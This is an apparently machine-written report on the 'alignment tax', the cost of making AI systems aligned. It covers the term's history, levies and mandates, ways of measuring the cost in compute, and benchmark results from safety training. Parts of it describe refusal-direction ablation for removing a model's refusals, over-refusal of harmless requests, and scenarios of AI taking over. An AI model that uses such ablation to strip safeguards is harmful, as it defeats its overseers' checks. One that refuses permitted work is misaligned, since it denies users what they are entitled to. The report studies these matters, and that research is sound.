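# Alignment taxes: what aligned AI costs, and whether levies or legal requirements should pay for it

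## Two meanings of "alignment tax"

An alignment tax is what developers give up to make an AI system do what people want, compared with building an equally capable system without that care. They may spend more money or computing, finish months later, or end up with a product that does some tasks less well. AI safety researchers have used the term since the late 2010s, and their usage normally has nothing to do with governments. The term can also be read literally, as a tax that a government charges developers whose systems are not aligned, and several authors have proposed such charges.

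A large language model trained only on text from the internet writes fluently, but it continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions or decline dangerous ones. The company that trained it could sell it as it is, or it could pay people to write good sample answers and rank the model's outputs, train the model further on their answers and rankings, test the result, and release a better-behaved product later. For OpenAI's GPT-3, the second option took about nine months, according to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* by Jan Leike, then a researcher at the company. Once OpenAI had the data and code from that round, it could produce a fairly good model in three months.

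Nine months is a long time if a competitor takes the first course. Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious safeguards that also hindered some legitimate uses. Two rivals, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer safeguards and attracted more users. The products also differed in other ways, as Leike concedes, so the safeguards may explain only part of the gap.

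In this report, an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants. Its capability is how well it can perform tasks, whatever it is trying to do. An aligned system may still misunderstand a request or lack the skill to carry it out, and a very capable system may be very good at pursuing the wrong goal. Compute is the computation used to train a model and to run it each time a user submits a query. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers can use to compare models.

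### From added time to a "tax"

The idea of an alignment tax predates the term. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, published on the website Arbital on 22 February 2017, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an aligned system takes longer to build because it needs extra code and testing and rules out some of the fastest ways of working. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities.) He described the burden as added time and did not call it a tax.

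The full argument, on the Alignment Forum, compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One cuts every corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. Yudkowsky proposes that the careful project takes at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It would therefore need at least three years if the careless project needs two, and at least twelve if the careless project needs ten.

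Yudkowsky draws much of his support from other kinds of engineering. NASA wrote almost bug-free software for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. A space probe needs far more checking before launch if nobody can repair it afterward, and he suggests that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. He also describes work and delays specific to AI. A careful team would have to build separate tools to inspect the system, keep its code off outside cloud servers, and wait for people to approve major actions, which limits how fast everything else can go. It would also stop to investigate the first odd result instead of patching the problem and carrying on, as a careless team would.

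These comparisons make it plausible that a strict safety requirement lengthens a project, but they don't establish the 50 percent figure, which Yudkowsky offers as a normal working assumption. They also concern projects to build superhuman AI, which had no track record, so OpenAI's nine months with GPT-3 neither confirms nor refutes the figure. The form of the comparison lasted: two developers have the same knowledge and equipment, and only one insists on alignment.

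Paul Christiano gave this comparison its present name in a 2019 talk in San Francisco at Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people who try to do good as effectively as they can. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced him as a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team. The talk's text appeared in April 2020 as *Current work in AI alignment*. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* dates the first known use to this talk, on 29 August 2019, and notes that Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent or intelligent. He defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

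In Christiano's scheme, the alignment tax includes only the cost of alignment, not the cost of competence. Money that a developer spends on making a model better at arithmetic therefore doesn't count, even if better arithmetic also prevents accidents. The researcher Rohin Shah pointed out this distinction in a comment on *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019), the post containing the talk's main diagram.

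Later authors applied the term, which they took from speculation about superintelligence, to existing models. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, quoted in Wiktionary, sought a method without an alignment tax because the tax gives people a reason to use unaligned models that do the tasks better. The term is still used in economics. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses it in modelling how a company balances a model's safety against its usefulness.

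Definitions of the alignment tax differ in what they count. Wiktionary's covers only a loss of capability. The entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of this debate, also includes developer time and extra compute, and warns that the word "tax" can mislead people into thinking only of money. The wider definition is more useful because a developer whose aligned model scores worse can often make up the difference by spending more on compute or working on the model for longer. A definition based only on the final score would miss these costs. Leike's division into lost performance, development expense and delay is similarly broad.

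### Paying the tax or reducing it

The alignment tax could in principle fall anywhere between two extremes. At one extreme, which LessWrong labels "No Tax", a developer loses nothing by aligning a system and has no reason to release an unaligned one. At the other extreme, "Max Tax", *What is an alignment tax* says an aligned system would take forever to develop, need infinite compute or be completely useless. People would then have to choose between unaligned AI and no AI. Both entries say the actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

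The lower end may be below zero. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that this is possible because alignment work might make a system more useful. If customers of the company in the opening example prefer the model that follows instructions, part of the nine months was ordinary product development.

If the cost is positive but finite, Christiano sees two ways of dealing with it. One is to pay it, which requires a developer or government willing to accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The EA Forum's entry *Alignment tax* distinguishes persuading individual actors to pay from helping groups coordinate. The difference matters because a company that pays alone may lose customers to one that does not. Shah places much of AI policy in this category. He thinks better coordination among developers helps them both bear the technical costs of safety and handle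 AI's effects on society.

The other way is to reduce the tax through research, and Christiano distinguishes two routes. Researchers can advance kinds of AI that are easier to align, such as systems whose beliefs about the world people can read and check, until those systems compete with the rest. Or they can find ways to align the kinds of AI that already work best, including neural networks whose inner workings are opaque, without losing much performance.

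According to LessWrong, research only has to lower the cost of alignment enough that developers will choose to pay it, not eliminate it. How low the cost must be depends on what developers stand to lose by going without alignment, which a government can change.

### A tax in the literal sense

Aircraft noise is a simple example of the economics. A plane that lands at night wakes people who did not buy a ticket and have no share in the airline. Their lost sleep is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price leaves out. Because the airline does not bear this harm, it schedules more night landings than it would if it did. A government can charge a Pigouvian tax on each landing, equal to the harm that one more landing does to the residents. Airlines that value a night landing at more than the tax will pay it, and the others will move to the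 daytime. Alternatively, the government can impose a mandate, a direct legal requirement backed by penalties. For example, it can forbid landings after eleven o'clock or set a maximum noise level, and fine airlines that break the rule.

Real charges often match the harm less exactly than the theory requires. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) classes air traffic taxes that pay for noise reduction as user fees, which resemble Pigouvian taxes. A charge set to cover the cost of soundproofing may be higher or lower than the harm from one more flight.

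Konya and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, apply the Pigouvian idea to alignment. They argue that a misaligned AI system creates an externality because people have to do more work to reach the future they want, a burden the developer does not bear. They propose a tax that rises with the system's revenue and its degree of misalignment, so a perfectly aligned system would not be taxed. The law professor Yonathan Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, similarly objects that private firms collect the rewards of AI while society carries the risks, and combines corrective taxes on unsafe development with tax credits for safety research.

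Calling both the cost of alignment and the government's charge a tax causes confusion, because the cost is a reason for the charge. It is clearer to call the cost an "alignment tax" and the charge a levy.

An invented example shows how the two fit together. Suppose the aligned version of a product costs its developer $30 million more than the unaligned version, counting delay and lost sales. A $20 million levy on the unaligned version cuts the saving from leaving alignment out to $10 million, which may still be tempting. If the levy is above $30 million, the aligned version is cheaper. In general, if the alignment tax is *a* and the levy on the unaligned version is *L*, the advantage of going without alignment is *a* − *L*, which disappears once *L* reaches *a*. The levy doesn't change the alignment tax itself, since the work still takes the same engineers and the same number of months.

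A Pigouvian levy would equal *h*, the harm that the unaligned version does to outsiders. If the aligned version does no such harm, the developer chooses alignment whenever it costs less than the harm it prevents (*a* < *h*). In the example, the developer would choose alignment if the harm were $100 million, but would pay the levy and release the unaligned version if the harm were $10 million. On Pigouvian reasoning, releasing the unaligned version is the right result in that second case. Many people who worry about AI would reject that conclusion for the gravest harms, and *h* is much harder to estimate for a misaligned AI than for a noisy aircraft.

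A levy can move a developer from an unaligned system to an aligned one only if alignment is possible and the alignment tax is above zero. If the alignment tax is zero or negative, developers have no cost reason to leave alignment out, so a levy has little to correct. If alignment is impossible, no levy can bring about an aligned system, and a high enough levy works as a ban.

A levy also has to treat aligned and unaligned systems differently, because a charge that is the same for both leaves the gap at *a*. Many current proposals for taxing AI don't distinguish between them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies, and a tax on data centers' electricity use that Virginia lawmakers approved. These measures have other purposes, such as sharing AI's gains. If alignment takes extra computing,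 a tax on electricity would widen the gap.

Mandates affect the same decision differently. Besides their tax, Konya and colleagues sketch a licence that a developer could get and keep only while its AGI stayed above some threshold of alignment. Releasing a system without one would be illegal, with penalties that might include prison. A developer facing a levy can pay it and go ahead, but the licence would leave it no lawful choice except to bear the alignment tax or keep the system off the market. A government could also use both, and Faivre and Cen regard taxes as a complement to other rules.

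The burden that levies or mandates would place on developers depends on the size of the alignment tax at equal capability, which has to be measured. Even perfect measurements would not settle whether either policy should make developers bear that tax, because that is a question of economics and politics.

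## Measuring the cost of alignment at equal capability

Researchers usually report the alignment tax as the drop in a model's benchmark score after safety training. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. If a model averages *J*₀ on reasoning tasks before safety training and *J* afterward, its "safety tax" is *J*₀ − *J*, or zero if the score went up.

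The figure is easy to compute, and a developer can use it to detect that training did some damage, but it is a poor measure of cost. A four-point loss in mathematics and a four-point gain in programming can cancel in the average, and an overall improvement counts as zero. Nobody knows what a point is worth in dollars, and a point doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a simple formula to 1,324 scores that 179 AI models had earned on 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and

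score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Around that point the curve is steep, and near the two ends it is almost flat.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a fall from 50 to 45 percent corresponds to a loss of 0.20 units of capability, while a fall from 95 to 90 percent corresponds to a loss of 0.75 units. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, so the same five points equal about four months of progress in the first case and sixteen in the second. If the slope were 2, both losses would be half as large. Very close to the top of the scale, a model could lose a good deal of capability with little change in its score.

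Ho and colleagues' scale makes drops on different benchmarks comparable, but only by assuming that one number describes everything a model can do. Several Claude models did better than their formula predicts on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Safety training could likewise damage one skill and spare the others, and a single number would hide that. Ho and colleagues also concede that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means, which makes the scale hard to use for a company deciding whether to pay for alignment, because it needs a cost it can put in a budget.

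### Three costs and a conversion

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike divides the alignment tax into three parts. A performance tax is a loss of ability on some task compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is what the developer spends on alignment: researchers' time, computing, software and pay for people to rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a trained model and having one aligned well enough to release.

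Money and time already have usable units, but lost performance doesn't, so Leike proposes measuring it by how much more compute the aligned model needs to match the unaligned model's performance. Suppose the unaligned model reaches performance *Z* on some capability and the aligned one reaches only *Z*′. A developer can often close the gap by using more compute each time the model runs (inference compute), for example by having it produce several answers and keeping the best. If the aligned model needs T percent more inference compute to reach *Z*, the alignment tax on that capability is T percent.

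If the aligned model always has to produce two answers where the unaligned one produced one, it uses twice the compute, and the tax is 100 percent. In Leike's other example, the model needs four answers on 10 percent of its tasks and one on the rest. It uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original compute, so the tax is 30 percent. Leike gets 40 percent because he multiplies four by 10 percent, which includes the answer that the unaligned model would have produced anyway. By the same method, the tax in the two-answer example would be 200 percent. In general, if a share *f* of tasks needs *n* answers and the rest need one, the tax is *f*(*n* − 1).

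That formula leaves out the compute needed to pick the best of the four answers. The developer also has to know in advance which tasks are the difficult 10 percent. If it can't tell, it must produce four answers for every task, and the tax rises to 300 percent.

After the conversion, the three costs can be added together. Here is one way the earlier invented example could reach its $30 million alignment tax. The company expects to spend $50 million running the product, and a 30 percent tax adds $15 million. Alignment training costs $9 million. Release comes three months late, and each month of delay loses $2 million in profit, adding $6 million. A company can compare this total with a levy, which it could not do with a five-point drop on a mathematics test.

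Whether a tax is bearable depends on what it is a percentage of, as well as on its size. In a market where customers can easily switch suppliers, Leike thinks even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive. He then considers AI systems that a developer uses internally for alignment research. These systems should be aligned themselves, so they carry a performance tax too, but they don't compete for customers. Suppose that, with no tax, they would need compute worth 1 percent of the next model's development cost to align it. With a 1,000 percent tax, they would need eleven times as much compute, worth 11 percent of the development cost.

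A tenfold increase in compute is therefore affordable when it applies to a small part of the development budget. Leike adds the condition that the tax must not be much higher for the next generation of models, because the costs would then compound. If the tax rose from 1,000 to 10,000 percent, the same research would cost 101 percent as much as building the model.

### Where the conversion runs into trouble

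Leike's measure assumes that extra compute can recover the lost performance, but sometimes it can't. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines programs written by weaker and stronger models and accepted if they passed automatic tests. Tests miss some bugs, so a model that keeps trying until an attempt passes will sometimes return an incorrect program, and allowing more attempts doesn't make this less likely.

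Suppose an aligned model's attempts are correct 60 percent of the time, wrong but accepted by the tests 10 percent of the time, and wrong and rejected 30 percent of the time. If it retries until an attempt passes, its accuracy is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 86 percent, and it needs only about 1.43 attempts on average. More retrying can't raise its accuracy above this ceiling, so if the unaligned model scores 90 percent, the aligned one can never match it this way, and T has no finite value. The ceiling disappears if the checker never accepts a wrong answer, as with a program that verifies mathematical proofs. For ordinary code, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the harm from accepted bugs.

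Longer reasoning is another way to use more inference compute, but it can make a model less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models trivial questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and added irrelevant mathematical statements. Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100 percent correct to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning grew longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70 percent in its shortest answers and 30 percent in its longest. This is probably an unusual case, because Gema and colleagues built the tasks to find such failures, and the same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests. Still, it shows that a loss of capability can't always be measured by the extra compute needed to make up for it.

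Whether the tax is positive or negative can depend on how much compute both models get. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 result by Yue and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train models to solve problems with checkable answers. The trained models beat the originals when each had a few attempts per problem, but the originals solved more with tens to hundreds of attempts. This training taught reasoning rather than safety, but alignment training could have a similar effect. The aligned model would then appear to need less compute than the baseline at one attempt per problem and more at two hundred. A figure for T should therefore come with the number of attempts the baseline had.

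When more inference compute can't restore the score, training a larger model or training for longer still might. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) express a drop in capability in terms of training compute. They measured loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text, and noted that lowering it from 3 to 2 takes far more compute than lowering it from 10 to 9. So they trained four ordinary models of different sizes and fitted the curve ℓ = *αC*^(−*β*), where ℓ is the loss and *C* the training compute. The curve let them estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match an altered model's loss. If that is 38 percent less than the altered model used, the altered model has a 38 percent compute penalty.

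This penalty is the share of compute that was wasted, whereas Leike's percentage is the extra compute needed. A penalty of *x* corresponds to a tax of *x* ÷ (1 − *x*), if more training helps the altered model as much as it helps an ordinary one. A 5 percent penalty is therefore a tax of just over 5 percent, but a 38 percent penalty is a tax of 61 percent.

Extra training compute can also be roughly converted into a delay. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer whose alignment method takes 61 percent more training compute could instead wait a little over three months for methods to improve and then train on the original budget. The rate is very uncertain. Their estimates range from no improvement, in which case waiting never makes up the difference, to fiftyfold a year, which would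 shorten the wait to about six weeks.

#### Abilities nobody should have

Another difficulty is that some capability losses are intended and should not be counted as a cost. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English Wikipedia and steered what it learned about biology into a few designated parameters, which they then set to zero. Biology stood in for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. On biology articles the compute penalty was 99 percent, which is a tax of 9,900 percent by the formula above, even though removing that knowledge was the purpose of the experiment.

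The alignment tax is the capability the model lost unintentionally. The penalty was 38 percent on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which are close to biology, and about 5 percent on general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues also tried the simpler method of leaving out biology articles before training. The penalty was then 7 percent on the neighboring subjects and minus 10 percent on general knowledge, a gain that came from using the freed compute to train on other articles. An average over all the subjects would mix the intended loss, the side effects and the gain. The model had only 254 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial one, so the numbers mainly illustrate how to account for these effects.

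Someone still has to decide which losses are intended. A hospital researcher may need knowledge that a developer wants to keep from the public. Removing it makes the model less useful to that researcher, unless the developer also offers vetted users a version that retains it, as Shilov and colleagues suggest.

#### Choosing the unaligned baseline

Leike defines lost performance relative to a raw pretrained model, trained only on text, which is a weak baseline for most purposes. When people compared answers to typical requests, they preferred those from a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions over those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Leike thinks most customers would prefer the tuned models even if OpenAI spent a lot of extra inference compute on the raw ones. The tax measured against this baseline is well below zero, but the comparison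 is of little use for measuring what developers give up by being cautious, because few companies would consider selling the raw model.

A more informative baseline is the same model trained to be as useful as possible, with no training in caution. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) uses models trained only for helpfulness as its baseline for a related question, how much safety remains after later training. The starting model was unsuitable because its scores already reflected earlier decisions. In the experiments, models trained for helpfulness and then for safety ended up about as helpful as models trained only for safety, which suggests that a cost measured for one order of training may not hold for another.

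No baseline is free of alignment, however. A model that follows instructions is already partly aligned with what its operator wants. Comparing it with a fully aligned model therefore measures only the cost of the remaining alignment, such as refusing dangerous requests or staying honest under pressure. For questions about a company's incentives, the sensible baseline is the model it would sell if it didn't insist on that remaining alignment. That baseline becomes more aligned as customers come to expect better behavior.

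The amount of alignment matters too, since a developer can get the tax close to zero by hardly aligning the model. Two methods with a 10 percent tax are equally good only if they make the model equally safe. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluation and safety work go wrong, finds that the studies grouped under "alignment tax" measure different aspects of the trade-off, and it recommends measuring safety, fit with people's preferences and usefulness together.

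#### Costs that many models share

Some alignment work is done once and used many times. Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. He thinks aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken about the same effort. If the larger model cost ten times as much to develop, the same work would be 0.5 to 2 percent of its development cost. He notes that companies in practice put bigger teams on bigger models, so the percentage may not fall that far.

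How to spread the cost of developing an alignment technique across models depends on the decision being made. Suppose a technique costs $100 million to discover and $1 million to apply to each model. A company that already has the technique faces a tax of $1 million on its next model, because it can't recover the $100 million. A company deciding whether to start the research has to count both costs, which average $6 million per model if it expects to build twenty. Both figures are correct, and a report that gives only one can make alignment look almost free or rather expensive.

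Leike extends the argument to a hypothetical technique that would align models of any capability. Finding it would be a one-time expense for everyone. Suppose it would cost $*X*, including the performance tax on any AI systems that helped with the search, and humanity could raise $*Y* in time. Then all that matters is whether *Y* is greater than *X*. Lowering the tax saves money, but it changes the outcome only if *X* is close to *Y*. He doesn't count this research as a cost of aligning today's models, because aligning them doesn't require it.

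### A curve over capability levels

Leike warns that the methods used on current models will eventually stop working, particularly on tasks that people can't easily judge. A tax measured on one generation of models may then be a bad guide to the next. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) replaces the single number with a function that gives the level of safety *S* needed to avert the danger from a technology at each level of its capability *C*.

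He begins with two simple curves for *S*. The first levels off because some problems have a lasting solution. Once builders had fire-resistant materials, for example, they could use them in much larger buildings too. The second keeps climbing, as in computer security, where new systems keep creating new ways to attack. Most technologies combine the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they still use a little capacity in every transmission.

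To compare safety with capability, Cotton-Barratt measures both by the total investment in them, in dollars or months of researchers' work. The tax at a given capability level is then the ratio

τ(*C*) = *S*(*C*) ÷ *C*.

If a problem needs a fixed total of $1 billion of safety work, the tax is 100 percent when developers have put $1 billion into capability and 1 percent when they have put in $100 billion. If the required safety work grows in proportion to capability, the tax stays constant, and if it grows faster, the tax rises. Cotton-Barratt's percentages are safety investment as a share of capability investment, while Leike's 30 percent is the extra compute needed to run a model. Cotton-Barratt admits in a footnote that adding up research and running costs is somewhat messy, because the total depends on how much research people do and how much they run the models.

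He expects the curve to have a peak. A weak technology can't do much harm, so it needs little safety work. A mature one needs only routine precautions, because no important safety research is left to do. In between, people have to pay for both the precautions and the research that will eventually make them cheaper. He allows that the curve could have several peaks, or never rise above its final level if the safety research finishes early.

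Cotton-Barratt thinks that whether developers can coordinate to pay an alignment tax depends most on how high it peaks. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent of the capability budget should be fairly easy to bear, but one that reaches a thousand times that budget would take very serious coordination. A peak is also harder to handle if it comes suddenly or lasts a long time. In his tentative ranking, the level at which the tax finally settles, which competitors have to go on paying indefinitely, matters least.

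Each level of acceptable risk also has its own curve, since more safety work can nearly always lower the risk further. He expects the curves to lie close together where engineers understand a hazard well, so that a little extra spending greatly reduces the risk. He suggests that they may lie far apart for AI because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A claim that the alignment tax is 10 percent is therefore incomplete without both the capability and the level of risk.

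Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, adds that AI, unlike solar panels, can change its own curve. AI systems may come to do most of the research on both capability and safety. The required tax rises if they become good at capability research first, and falls if they become good at safety research first. They might also help companies and governments coordinate, which would make a high tax easier to meet.

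He guesses that the tax needed to avoid an existential catastrophe is low for the first AGI, highest when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman, and lower again for much stronger systems. He reasons that an AI about as able as people would struggle to build up independent power or run a leading laboratory in secret. By the time AI is far beyond human ability, its predecessors should have worked out much of the theory of aligning it. The middle period is dangerous because progress could be very uneven. AI systems may learn to improve capability sooner than safety, because capability is easier to score automatically.

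The decline after the peak depends on AI becoming good at questions that no experiment can settle in time. In the comments, Will Aldred gives only a 30 or 40 percent chance that superintelligence would be competent enough at philosophy by default. Cotton-Barratt replies that aligning a successor requires good judgment about whether informed people would regard the system's actions as terrible, not answers to every question in ethics. He thinks developers could train that judgment on smaller problems whose answers they know. He is not very confident in the overall picture, and no measurements support it yet, but it is a reason not to extrapolate linearly from a low tax on today's models.

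### When the costs can't be added together

Converting everything into money assumes that a developer can offset one kind of cost by saving on another. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, keeps the kinds separate for that reason. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready about as soon. These match Leike's categories fairly closely. The main difference is that Kokotajlo combines the costs of building and running a system, whereas Leike uses running costs to measure lost performance.

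Kokotajlo describes three futures, as illustrations, not forecasts, in which different advantages decide who wins. In one, the first AI to reach a certain level improves itself so quickly that its owners gain control of the future. A project that finishes a hundred days later loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half as expensive. In another, billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy over several decades. A hundred-day delay hardly matters there, and the designs with the best mix of price and performance win. In the last, rival factions spend almost ten years outmaneuvering each other, and the faction with the cleverest AI advisers wins, almost regardless of what the advisers cost to run.

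Leike's conversion works best in the gradual economy, where a buyer can choose between a cheaper model and a better one. In the hundred-day race, the invented example's figure of $6 million for a three-month delay would be meaningless, because no saving could compensate for finishing second. Among the factions, a 100 percent tax on inference would be tolerable if doubling the compute restored the quality of the advice. The cases that matter would be those in which it couldn't.

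The same alignment method can therefore be practical in one future and useless in another. Kokotajlo's example is value learning, training a state-of-the-art AI to have human values. He expects it to add little to the price and reduce performance only slightly, but to take a long time to get right, so it would suit the gradual economy but fail in the race. He suggests hoping for something in between, with moderate pressure to finish early. Extreme pressure would leave no time for alignment, while without any pressure competition would continue for decades, and even a small saving from leaving alignment out could decide who survives.

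## How large the measured cost is and when it falls below zero

Measurements of the alignment tax range from a slight gain to the loss of half a model's reasoning accuracy. Most are changes in benchmark scores on fairly small models that anyone can download, and the results depend heavily on the training method. In 2026 OpenAI added internal figures for compute and lost time.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the alignment tax. They reported in 2021 that the tax depended on a model's size. Mild interventions, such as a prompt containing examples of a helpful and honest assistant, made small models somewhat less capable but did not hurt large ones.

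The alignment tax on OpenAI's InstructGPT was positive on some standard tests but negative when measured by users' preferences. Its first version did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of question answering and translation, according to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the later training removed most of this gap. People still preferred the much smaller InstructGPT to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt.

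According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found that training on human preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was merging the parameters of different versions of the model.

### What safety training costs reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest losses. The study took s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions with suitable responses, going through the set five times. One version of the experiment used the DirectRefusal dataset, in which every response was the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other used the SafeChain dataset, in which the responses contained long reasoning written for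 each question.

They then tested the model on competition mathematics, a broader set of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test that requires PhD-level knowledge. They also asked it 1,000 new harmful questions and had another model judge the answers. Before safety training, s1.1-32B averaged 63.4 percent on the three reasoning tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of the harmful questions. SafeChain lowered these figures to 56.3 and 30.8 percent. DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8 percent, but reasoning accuracy fell to 32.5 percent. That is below the 40.8 percent scored by Qwen-32B-instruct, the ordinary model that became s1.1-32B after training in reasoning.

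Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models with the same origin. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers on GPQA, then the percentage of harmful answers.

| Model | No safety training | SafeChain | DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 / 60.4 | 51.5 / 30.8 | 35.4 / 0.8 |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6 / 50.7 | 54.6 / 42.1 | 40.4 / 6.3 |
| LIMO32B | 49.5 / 29.5 | 41.4 / 30.5 | 34.9 / 1.2 |

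Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when developers train for one after the other. Their LIMO32B result with SafeChain doesn't fit a trade-off, because the model lost eight points on GPQA and also became very slightly more harmful.

The losses probably overstate what a careful developer would face. The safety stage contained only safety examples, without the mixing that had restored most of InstructGPT's scores. Training on a thousand examples that all contained the same brief thought may also have taught the models to stop reasoning early, which would lower their mathematics scores whatever the examples were about. Jiang and colleagues, who created SafeChain, had reported that it improved reasoning on some benchmarks, so the direction of the effect is disputed.

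Training on eight high-end processors took only about ten minutes with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain. Nearly all of the alignment tax was therefore lost performance, apart from the work of preparing the examples.

### Methods that lose less

DeepSeek32B lost only one point when trained on SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because a larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so they resembled DeepSeek32B's own output. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* pursues the same idea. It also describes a method by Chen and colleagues that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while training the rest for safety. Sun and colleagues first teach the model to reason about safety, then select training questions of moderate difficulty, and finally reward it for safe behavior that a program can check.

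These methods reduce the tax but may not eliminate it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* notes that a slight loss persisted after Lin and colleagues' remedies and after a later method that accounts for the difficulty of training examples. The survey goes further when it defines the tax, stating that safety training will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance. *EvalSafetyGap* rejects that assumption, and the more recent results support that rejection.

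*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tested a safety training method called ABS-Align on four models with between two and eight billion parameters. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.15 points to a gain of 0.69. Scores on three other tests, which cover science and common sense, changed by less than four points in either direction. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, all four models gained between 9 and 14 points.

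Averaged over all five tests, all four models improved by 0.7 to 3.1 points. Without TruthfulQA, three got slightly worse, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Whether ABS-Align has a negative tax therefore depends on whether avoiding misconceptions counts as a capability or as part of the safety the developer wanted. The tests also involve little long reasoning, so the small losses don't show whether a model would have kept its skill at competition mathematics.

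Developers can also begin alignment earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's pretraining data to give it better tendencies before any safety training. The effect on general capability appeared marginal. The method is easier to adopt because it needs no new algorithm or architecture. A technique that complicates training makes more work for developers even if scores stay the same.

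The alignment tax may sometimes be low because the training barely changed the model's capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses the shallow alignment hypothesis, which holds that some training has more effect on when a model refuses than on what it knows or how it reasons. Such a model would also keep its original dangerous abilities. The evidence comes from selected models and doesn't show that all safety training works this way, but it is a reason to be suspicious of a method with no alignment tax.

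### Refusing harmless requests

A developer can also reduce harmful answers by making a model refuse too much. One of Huang and colleagues' example questions asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. They treat answering it as a clear violation of the safety rule, although a language student might reasonably want to know. If a test contains many such questions, some of the measured gain in safety is a loss of usefulness. Reasoning benchmarks won't reveal that loss, because a model has no reason to refuse a geometry problem. Leike similarly cautions that people's preference for InstructGPT didn't take content restrictions into account.

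To isolate the cost of refusals, researchers need a version of the same model that doesn't refuse. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) makes one by editing the model's parameters. Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had found that refusals depend largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity. If *r* is a vector of length one in that direction and *W* is a matrix of parameters that writes to the model's internal state, the edited matrix is

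*W*′ = *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*.

The subtraction removes whatever *W* would have written along *r*, so the model can no longer produce the usual signal to refuse but keeps most of its other abilities. *Who Pays More for Safety?* applies the edit to the most capable model in each of four families, with 27 to 72 billion parameters. It compares the original and edited versions in different languages, because an average over English tests could hide a much higher cost for people who use the model in another language. The paper leaves out smaller models because they follow instructions poorly outside English, which would make the comparison hard to interpret.

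The edited model is a good baseline for measuring the cost of refusals, but not the cost of alignment as a whole, because it still follows instructions and keeps most of its other training. If the edit itself slightly weakens the model, the comparison will understate the cost of refusals.

### Monitoring and lost time at OpenAI

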